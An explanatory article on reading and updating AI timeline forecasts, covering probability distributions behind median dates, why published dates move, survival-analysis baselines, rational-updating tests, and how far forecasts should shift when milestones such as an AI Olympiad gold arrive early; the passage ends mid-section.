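# How to tell whether an AI timeline has shortened: updating forecasts and the search for a clear warning signal

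## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for one to shorten?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, such as doing a programmer's whole job or matching people across most cognitive work. Forecasters revise their timelines over time. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that builds quantitative models of AI progress, wrote that he had moved his estimate for an AI able to replace human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the remark in a survey of similar revisions from the same weeks.

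A forecast date may move because AI itself has changed, or because what outsiders know about it has. But it can also move because time has passed, someone has rebuilt the forecasting model, or the question has changed slightly. A forecast given as a single year also leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

### The distribution behind the date

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches the capability in question. For any date, it gives the chance that AI has reached the capability by then. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of this. Both of Lifland's years are medians, so when he says "2027", he still sees roughly even odds that the capability comes later. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance, and the 90th percentile is the date by which they see a 90% chance.

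A timeline can also take the form of a yearly chance of arrival, meaning the probability that the capability arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. This form makes it easy to see how little a median pins down. Here are two invented forecasts, both with a median ten years away:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of arrival | 6.7% in every year | 1% for five years, then 12.1% |
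| Arrival within 3 years | 19% | 3% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 75% | 86% |

The probability of arrival within the next three years is about six times as high under A as under B, which matters to anyone deciding what to prepare for in that period, even though both forecasters would answer "ten years" if asked. The forecasts also differ on the mode, the single most likely year of arrival. Under A it is the first year, because arrival in any later year requires that nothing happened before it (the chance of arrival in exactly the tenth year is only 3.6%). Under B it is the sixth year.

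Real forecasts differ in shape just as much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's dates for the full automation of coding. Kokotajlo and Halstead had the same 10th percentile, January 2027, but their medians were fourteen months apart (November 2027 and January 2029) and their 90th percentiles almost twenty years apart (April 2030 and January 2050). Lifland's median was January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070. Long right-hand tails like that are common, so a forecaster can sound confident about the near future while giving real weight to the second half of the century.

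Confusion between these summary figures has already led to false news reports. The year in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a mode. The following winter, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared that mode with an output of the group's new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains the errors. The new figure was the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many runs with random parameters. The parameters were also Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but nobody could have learned that by comparing the two numbers in the headlines.

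### What the date is a date of

A milestone is a defined capability whose arrival someone can date. A timeline's target is the distant milestone it forecasts, and nearer milestones are evidence of when the target will arrive.

The best-known target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It has no agreed definition, so every survey must supply its own. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding one. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date for such a system was 2050.

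The AI Futures Project forecasts other milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which Lifland's remark was about. It arrives roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than keep only the best human researchers, working without AI. A later milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

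So a 2027 date for SAR and a 2050 date for AGI do not amount to a 23-year disagreement. An AI might run a laboratory's research and still fail at some accounting tasks, or cost too much to meet the Institute's price condition. But the different definitions probably explain only part of the gap. In April 2025 Lifland estimated only one year between an AI that codes better than the best engineers and one that matches top experts at everything. An expert who shared that view could hardly expect SAR in 2027 and AGI only in 2050. Nobody can say how much of the gap is real disagreement about the world until both groups answer the same question.

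Even the same group, using the same evidence, gives different odds for different targets. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said SAR was likely to arrive in 2027, but gave only a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz lists a wider range of events that people mean by "timelines", including the first system with a given capability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

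The nearer milestones mostly come from measurements, such as benchmark scores and time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR publishes, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam explains that the usual rates are 50% and 80%. He objects that tasks a computer can grade are tidier than real work, on which he finds far shorter horizons.

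A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 37 benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, probably with more internal tests. The scores have error margins. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The AI Futures Project puts current growth at 15 points a year, and at that rate the interval covers more than five months of progress.

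### Four reasons why a published date moves

New evidence about AI was a large part of why Lifland shortened his timeline. He and his colleagues said their biggest single influence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, its 95% confidence interval (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's findings that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

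This was a surprise by the group's own numbers. Outsiders have to take some of it on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, the evidence was real but older than the revisions, and the sudden jump in the forecasts is a poor guide to when AI sped up.

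Forecast dates also move as time passes. Each year without the milestone rules out some of the early possibilities and pushes the median later. The forecaster behind Forecast A, for instance, will still say "ten years from now" next year and the year after, so the published date moves a year later every year even if nothing surprising happens.

A timeline can also change because forecasters change their model or method. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that the forecast date for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later under the new model than under the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The later date may well have been the better forecast, but the change came mostly from correcting earlier reasoning, not from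 any AI system becoming worse.

Forecasts often change because of new evidence and new methods at the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists results from new AI models, a new version of METR's test suite and a lower bar for what counts as enough capability among the reasons its median moved earlier. Only part of such a shift should count as new evidence about AI progress. It also matters whether a date is a forecasting model's output or the forecaster's own adjusted view. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's.

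Finally, the question or the people answering it may have changed. The AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder", which FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, describes as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The project now forecasts the Automated Coder, which it regards as a somewhat weaker milestone. A forecaster would expect a weaker milestone to arrive sooner, even if their views about AI progress hadn't changed.

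Long records are especially prone to this. AI Futures Project has published a graph of Kokotajlo's median date for AGI since 2018, and its points come from different kinds of statements, including a forecast of human–machine parity on the prediction site Metaculus, a 2020 remark about a "point of no return", and a 2023 estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on his having given a 30% chance by 2040. The graph is still useful, and the fall from 2070 to around 2030 is far too big for wording to explain. But differences in wording could explain a change of a year or two.

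Survey results also depend on who responds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would manage software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) and 2037 among the public. A survey that drew on experts one year and superforecasters the next would report a date two years earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. To avoid this problem when measuring change on a repeated question about AI's impact on society by 2040, the Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times.

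Of all these causes, only new evidence is news about the world. The others can be perfectly good reasons to publish a different date.

### An earlier date or a shorter wait

An AI timeline can shorten in two senses: the forecast date can move earlier, or less time can remain until that date. The two can disagree. In August 2021, Kokotajlo's median was 2029, about eight years away. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about five years away. His timeline had lengthened by a year and a half in the first sense and shortened by three years in the second.

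A shorter wait until the forecast date is weaker evidence that a timeline has shortened than an earlier date is, because the wait shrinks by a year every year even if the date stays fixed. The date can't move earlier just because the milestone hasn't arrived, since that only removes probability from years that have already passed. If the date does move earlier, something else must have changed, though it may be a new forecasting model or a looser definition of the milestone.

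A timeline can shorten even if its median stays the same. A forecaster who moved from Forecast B to Forecast A on the same day would keep a median ten years away but raise the chance of arrival within three years from 3% to 19%. For most practical purposes, that timeline has shortened a great deal. Comparing the probability of arrival by a fixed calendar date, for the same milestone and under the same assumptions, reveals the change.

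### Forecasts with conditions attached

Those assumptions are easy to miss. The dates for superhuman coders in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assume no large-scale catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. Later forecasts from the same project were less clear. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its supplementary materials had implied the forecasts were adjusted for slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming they were not. The group now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

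Whether a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development can affect its dates more than a year's worth of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and 20% if governments or companies do. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, so the median date falls after the end of 2028. If the chance of a slowdown rises to 50%, the unconditional probability drops to 40%, while the conditional forecast stays at 60%. The distinction mattered in late 2026 because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Anyone who thought the call would succeed had reason to expect later dates than the AI Futures Project was publishing, without disputing its technical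 analysis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional in a different way. Its panel first gave the probability that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median answer was 80%), and then gave a date assuming this happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' unconditional chance for 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The same calculation turns their 75% chance for 2065 into about 60%, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the 2050s. This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of separate answers, but it moves the best-known number in the survey several years later without any change in the experts' opinions.

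## How does a forecast move when nothing surprising happens?

The median of a timeline moves later as years pass without the milestone, so a forecaster who publishes a later date may have learned nothing unexpected. Baseline movement is the change in a forecast that the passing of time alone would produce. A timeline has shortened if the new date is earlier than the baseline date, which can be years later than the date the forecaster first published.

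### Where the median goes

Let S(t) be the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t, counting in years from the first forecast. S starts at 1 and falls, and the median is the time at which it reaches one half. Now suppose that s years go by without the milestone. The forecaster can discard every possibility in which it arrived before then, which leaves a total probability of S(s). Half of what remains must lie beyond the new median, so the new median is the time m that solves

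S(m) = S(s)/2.

In *reslife*, Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023) give an equivalent formula for the remaining wait, m − s. Their software does these calculations for survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last.

How far the median moves depends on the shape of the original forecast. Here are three invented forecasts that all start with a median of ten years, before and after four years without the milestone:

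| | Uniform over 20 years | Constant yearly chance | Falling yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S(t) | 1 − t/20 | 2^(−t/10) | 1/(1 + t/10) |
| S(4) | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| New median | year 12 | year 14 | year 18 |
| Remaining wait | 8 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| Chance of arrival by year 10 (was 50%) | 38% | 34% | 30% |

In the uniform case, S(4) is 0.8, and S falls to half of that, 0.4, in year 12. In the last column, S(4) is 10/14, and S falls to half of that, 5/14, in year 18. Each uneventful year moves the median later by six months in the uniform case, one year with a constant chance and two years with a falling one. The earliest and latest medians end up six years apart, but the chances of arrival by year 10 differ by only eight percentage points.

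So a forecast date that stays the same for four years may reflect a real shortening. The forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance should have moved her date to year 14. If she still says year 10, and still thinks the chance is the same every year, she must have raised that yearly chance from 6.7% to 10.9%. Something has persuaded her that AI is closer than she thought, even though her published date hasn't changed.

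The baseline can also be almost flat. Under Forecast B in the previous section, the first five years were likely to be quiet, so four quiet years move the median by only about four months.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 in August 2021 to December 2030 in January 2026. Whether his timeline shortened or lengthened depends on the shape of his first forecast. If it had one of the three shapes in the table, scaled to a median eight years away, time alone would have moved the median to late 2031, the end of 2033 or 2038. December 2030 is earlier than all of these, so his timeline would have shortened. If his forecast was shaped more like Forecast B, the baseline barely moved and his timeline lengthened. We can't tell which happened from the two medians alone.

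### What a forecaster learns from waiting

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) mostly explains why the same four years move one forecast by two years and another by eight. If a forecaster knows the yearly chance of an event and that chance never changes, she learns nothing about the future by waiting. A radioactive atom with a known half-life, for example, is no closer to decaying after a century than it was at the start.

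But if she doesn't know the yearly chance, every year without the milestone is evidence that the chance is low. She gives less weight to high values because they would probably have produced an arrival by now. Ord works through the case where every constant rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely. In the long run, S(t) becomes proportional to 1/t, and the median remaining wait equals the time already spent waiting. The falling-chance forecast in the table behaves this way if we imagine that the effort had already run for ten years when the forecast began. The median remaining wait is then ten years, and four years later it is fourteen. Ord points out that this can happen without any change in the atom (or the technology), because the observer has learned something. The effect eventually fades if she is certain that the rate is above some minimum.

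Tom Davidson applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He treated each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and updated on the failure of every trial up to 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains how the size of the update depends on the number of "virtual successes", which represents how sure the forecaster was at the start. If she starts with a 1 in 100 chance per year and then sees 100 failures, her estimate for the next year halves to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but drops only to 1 in 110 with ten. The falling-chance forecast in the table follows the same rule, with one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1 in 11.

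A forecaster may also think the milestone might never arrive. Suppose she gives that a 20% chance and otherwise expects it to have a constant chance of arriving each year, chosen so that her median is again ten years away. After four quiet years, her median is close to year 16. After about fourteen, she no longer has a median, because she now thinks it more likely than not that the milestone will never arrive.

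### When progress is on schedule

All these calculations assume that the forecaster sees only whether the milestone has arrived. Anyone following AI also sees plenty of other evidence, such as benchmark scores and time horizons. Epoch AI notes that Davidson's framework is the wrong tool when the forecaster knows what fraction of the progress towards a goal has already been made.

Suppose a milestone will arrive when a capability score has risen by 100 points. A forecaster's best guess is that the score will rise by 10 points a year, though she isn't sure of the pace. Four years later, it has risen by 40 points. At 10 points a year, the remaining 60 points will take six more years, so her median should still be year 10, and her timeline has not shortened relative to what she expected.

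But on-schedule progress keeps the forecast date fixed only to the extent that her uncertainty was about the pace. Suppose instead that she knew the pace would be 10 points a year but thought the milestone was equally likely to need any number of points from 0 to 200. After four years the score is up 40 points, again exactly on schedule, and the milestone hasn't arrived. She now knows that it needs between 40 and 200 points, with a median of 120, which the score will reach in year 12. This is the uniform case from the table.

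Most AI timelines contain both kinds of doubt. Forecasters don't know how fast the scores will rise or what score an AI would need to replace a laboratory's researchers. The right baseline therefore lies somewhere between a fixed date and the date that the passage of time alone would give. An outsider can't work it out unless the forecaster has published more than a median.

### What should stay the same on average

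A rational forecaster should not expect her probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date to change. Today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the rule is also called "conservation of expected evidence". The probability of arrival by 2035 is the average of the probabilities she would assign after each thing she might learn tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to learn it. If that average were higher than her current probability, she would already have reason to raise her probability today.

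The constant-chance forecast is a convenient check. At the start, the chance of arrival by year 10 is 50%. After four years there are two possibilities:

- The milestone has arrived, which had a 24% chance, and the probability is now 100%.
- It has not arrived, which had a 76% chance, and the probability is now 34%.

The average is 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 34%, or 50% after rounding.

The forecaster can predict the direction of her next update without breaking this rule. At the outset, she thinks it 76% likely that her probability will be lower in four years. But she can't lower it now, because the less likely rise of 50 points balances the likely fall of 16.

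Median dates do not follow the same rule in general. In the example, if the milestone hasn't arrived after four years, the median moves to year 14. If it has arrived, the date is known, and it falls on average 1.9 years after the start. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected median of about 11.1, a year later than her original median. She can foresee this and should still give year 10 as her median today, because half of her probability lies before it. In the uniform case, the same calculation gives exactly 10, but only because that forecast's median and mean are equal.

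The mean date does satisfy the rule whenever it is finite. In the constant-chance case it starts at 14.4 years, and its expected value after four years is still 14.4. But a mean depends on the whole right-hand tail, including dates centuries away that nobody can estimate well, and for the falling-chance forecast it is infinite. For the same reason, *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) recommends medians and other percentiles as substitutes. The probability by a fixed date is bounded and obeys the rule, so it is the best choice for checking a forecaster's consistency.

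### How much movement is too much?

The averaging rule does not directly determine how often a forecaster should change her mind, but Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a test from it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure a probability's movement by adding up its squared changes. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates by the rules of probability, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

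The proof takes one line. If the forecast goes from p to q, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p today, and the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Over the life of a forecast, uncertainty falls from p(1 − p) to zero, because in the end everyone knows whether the milestone arrived in time. A forecast that starts at 20% should accumulate 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of movement on average, and one that starts at 50% should accumulate 0.25.

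A forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed date might go from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and then to 50% again. Each swing adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of her squared changes, for a total of 0.27. That is already well above the 0.16 she should expect over the forecast's whole life, and the question is still open. Meanwhile, her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25.

This looks bad, but it doesn't prove that she is irrational, because the equality holds on average over all the ways events might have gone, and she has lived through only one of them. Perhaps a striking result came out, failed to replicate and was then confirmed. We can also bound how unusual her path is. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 40% chance (20/50) of ever reaching 50%. To fall back to 20%, her probability of no arrival has to rise from 50% to 80%, which has at most a 62.5% chance (50/80). Climbing to 50%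 again has at most a 40% chance, so all three swings together have at most a 10% chance. Even this overstates the case against her, since the turning points were chosen after seeing the path. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest general bound would let us call her irrational, at the usual 5% threshold, only once total movement had reached 3.2, which would take 36 such swings.

Too little movement is even harder to prove from a single path. Suppose the constant-chance forecaster publishes her probability of arrival by year 10 every year. If the milestone never comes, she will make ten downward revisions in a row, from 50% to zero. Her total movement will be only about 0.026, a tenth of the average for a forecast that starts at 50%. She updated correctly each time, though a run of revisions in the same direction can look like slow updating. The average is higher because it includes the cases in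 which the milestone arrives and her forecast jumps to 100%.

The test is much more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting could inflate the figure, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. An average can also hide opposite mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both habits might revise her timeline after every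 minor model release and still revise it too little when something important happens.

This test has two limitations when applied to AI timelines. First, someone with a mistaken model of AI progress can pass it by updating consistently within that model. Second, most forecasters publish dates, which have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be highly likely for some rational forecaster, because the rare outcomes that balance it can be arbitrarily extreme. Published medians are even harder to test, since a rational forecaster's median needn't stay the same on average.

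### Expecting to be more worried later

A single record rarely proves that a forecaster made a mistake, but she can examine her own expectations before the evidence comes in. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, argued for this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He was writing about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the argument applies equally to the probability of AGI by a fixed date. He noticed that people often became much more worried when a new model came out, even if they had expected AI to get that good. If they can foresee this reaction and think it will be justified, they should be more worried already.

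He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% because current systems don't frighten her, she has left out evidence she already expects to see.

A forecaster can make the same mistake with an AI timeline. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI will manage some hard research task within a year, and says she would raise her AGI forecast to 50% if it did. Even if failure would lower her forecast to zero, her probability today should be at least 0.6 × 50% = 30%. She can raise her current number, decide that success on the task would move her forecast less than she supposed, or lower her confidence that an AI will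 manage it.

Carlsmith also gives a limit on how far a rational person can expect her forecast to move. The chance that her probability will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x, so she can't think it more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold. The 40% in the swinging forecast above comes from this rule. The limit matters for anyone who starts with a low probability. Forecast B gave the milestone a 3% chance of arriving within three years, so the forecaster should have seen at most about a one-in-six chance of ever revising that to 19%.

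A predictable increase is not always a mistake, though. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a passenger on a river boat. He thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill him, so his chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign a mile before the place where it would have been. Most likely he will see no sign, and his estimate will rise to 10%. He can foresee this rise but shouldn't raise his estimate yet, because he might still see a sign, and then it would fall to zero. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position. She should expect her worry to grow as AGI gets nearer, and then to fade. But the rise has to be small. If the passenger's estimate jumps to 50% when he sees no sign, his earlier estimate must have been wrong.

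The argument also holds only if the later reaction is the better judgement. A person with a flying phobia knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, since he will have seen more evidence by then, but he regards this as a judgement call. He is also unsure how well the simple theory fits the way people's worry varies from day to day, depending on which considerations they have in mind.

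Forecasters also shouldn't keep a bad estimate just to stay consistent. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built, but he realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that when he actually encountered one. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such a revision less than 50% likely, and he doubts that the evidence he had seen since 2021 was strong enough to justify it. He concludes that he may have just been wrong in 2021, and that in such cases it is best to say "oops" and move straight to the better number.

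## How far should a forecast move when a capability arrives early?

When a milestone arrives early, the right update depends on how much more likely that was if the target is near than if it is far off. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. To update on an observation, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose she gives AGI by 2040 a 25% chance, so her odds are 1 to 3. If the early milestone was twice as probable if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't, her odds double to 2 to 3, and her probability rises to 40%. If the milestone was equally improbable either way, she shouldn't change her forecast, however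 surprising the milestone was.

### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a prediction about AI progress on which they clearly disagreed. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the world's best school students have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold in it under the contest's time limits, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

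In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores. The prediction market Manifold had a question on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that would resolve to yes if either bettor acknowledged a success. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the win shifts the odds between their views by a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky's view. Christiano called this "1 bit" of credit, a bit being one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92/84), because both men had thought that outcome likely.

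The factor stays at two no matter how remarkable the gold medal seems in hindsight. It would also have been two if Christiano had said 33% and Yudkowsky 67%. Yudkowsky could have gotten a larger factor only by naming a higher probability beforehand, which Christiano invited him to do. One commenter said 30%, which gives a factor of 3.75 relative to Christiano's forecast.

Even a factor of two may be too large an update. Another commenter called that "far too strong", because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have updated by a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose whole picture of AI is right. Observers also had other evidence about the two men, and that evidence wasn't independent of the bet's result.

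The odds on a timeline also need a separate update from the odds between two forecasters. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds too, but here the reason is that he thought gold was twice as likely if powerful AI was coming by 2040. To be consistent with his 8% forecast for gold, he must have given it about a 12.8% chance in that case and 6.4% otherwise. Failure should then have lowered his 25% to 23.7%, a drop so small that he might not have published it.

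### From one date to another

A yes-or-no bet leaves out how early the event came. The commenter who objected to the factor of two also pointed out that a gold in 2022 should have counted for more than one in 2025. To update a timeline, a forecaster needs a rule that converts the date of a milestone into a new date for the target.

There is a simple one if she thinks about waiting times in proportions, so that a milestone is as likely to take half the expected time as twice the expected time. More exactly, suppose the logarithms of the two waits are jointly normal. She then needs a median for each wait, a spread for each (σ1 for the milestone and σ2 for the target, the standard deviations of the log waits), and the correlation r between the log waits. Define the log surprise as the logarithm of the milestone's actual wait divided by its median. The target's log median shifts by

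r × (σ2/σ1) × log surprise.

Suppose her medians are 4 years for the milestone and 16 for the target, with σ1 = 0.6 and σ2 = 0.8. The milestone arrives in year 2. She had given it a 12% chance of coming that soon, and the log surprise is ln(2/4) = −0.69. With r = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.6 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.8, so the target's log median falls by 0.55 and its median to 16 × 0.5^0.8, or about 9.2 years. With r = 0.2, the median falls only to about 13.3 years.

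| | Before | After, r = 0.2 | After, r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median for the target | year 16 | year 13.3 | year 9.2 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 5.7 to 45 | 4.9 to 36 | 4.0 to 21 |
| Chance of arrival by year 10 | 28% | 36% | 55% |

All these years count from the first forecast, so at r = 0.6 about seven years remain. Strictly, she should also rule out the target having arrived by year 2, but the chance of that was less than 1%, and removing it moves the medians by only about a month. If the milestone had arrived late, in year 8, the same rule would have moved the median at r = 0.6 out to about year 28.

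She could instead subtract the two years by which the milestone was early, which gives year 14. That would be right if the time from the milestone to the target were unrelated to the time to the milestone. At r = 0.2 the formula gives a slightly larger update, because an early milestone also suggests that the rest will go a little faster.

The correlation, r, is hard to estimate because the target has never arrived, so nobody can measure how closely its date follows the milestone's. Past pairs of milestones offer some guidance, but a forecaster mostly has to judge how uncertain the target's date will remain once the milestone has been reached. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an example in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His milestone was an AI that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time. He expected automating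 research engineering to take around two more years after that, and automating the rest of AI research to take between three months and a year and a half more. Learning the milestone's exact date would not settle how long either step takes. It is also best to choose r beforehand, as Christiano in effect did, because afterwards it is easy to pick the value that gives the date one already favours.

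### The pace rule

Many people use a quicker method, the pace rule. They take the time the forecast put between the milestone and the target, and divide it by how fast events have moved relative to the forecast. In the example, the milestone took two years instead of four, so events have moved twice as fast as expected. The 12 years forecast between milestone and target become six, which puts the target in year 8. Readers of *AI 2027* have used the same method to work out how late its later events will be.

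The pace rule is the special case of the formula with perfect correlation and equal spreads. The multiplier is then exactly one, so every forecast wait halves. Under these assumptions, the wait for the target is always the same multiple of the wait for the milestone (here, four times), so anyone who accepted them would know the target's exact date as soon as the milestone arrived. Other assumptions can give the same median by coincidence, as r = 0.75 does with the spreads above, but there is no reason to treat them as the default.

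The rule can fail even if progress has sped up, because progress that speeds up further progress doesn't scale evenly. Suppose a capability score starts at zero. People add one point a year, and AI, by speeding up its own development, adds points at an annual rate of a quarter of the current score. The score should reach the milestone of 6.9 points in year 4 and the target of 214 points in year 16. Suppose it reaches the milestone in year 2 instead.

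- If people are more productive than the forecaster thought, adding 2.65 points a year, the target arrives in year 12.2.
- If AI contributes more than she thought, at a rate of about 105% of the score instead of 25%, the target arrives in year 5.1.

The pace rule gives year 8 either way. That would be correct if both contributions had doubled, but she can't tell from the milestone's date whether they did. Early on, human work accounts for most of the progress, so a change in its productivity has a large effect on the milestone and a small one on the target. The reverse is true of a change in AI's own contribution.

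An early milestone may also mean that AI is further along than expected but not progressing any faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* illustrates this with a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially until the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Suppose a forecaster who believed 1.2 becomes convinced of 2. Uplift minus one is then 1 instead of 0.2, which is 2.3 doublings further along. If it doubles every year, the Automated Coder will arrive 2.3 years sooner than she had expected, whether she had expected it in five years or in twenty. Because the growth rate hasn't changed, she should subtract those years from her forecast rather than divide the remaining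 time by a speed.

### Why was it early?

A milestone can arrive early because AI progress in general is faster than the forecaster thought, because this task was easier than she thought, or because developers put unusual effort into it. Faster general progress will also bring the target closer, but an easy task or unusual effort may not.

If a change in the general pace affects both waits in the same proportion, the formula's multiplier, r(σ2/σ1), is the share of the log surprise that the forecaster attributes to general progress. At r = 0.6 the multiplier was 0.8, so she attributed 80% of the surprise to general progress and 20% to something about the task.

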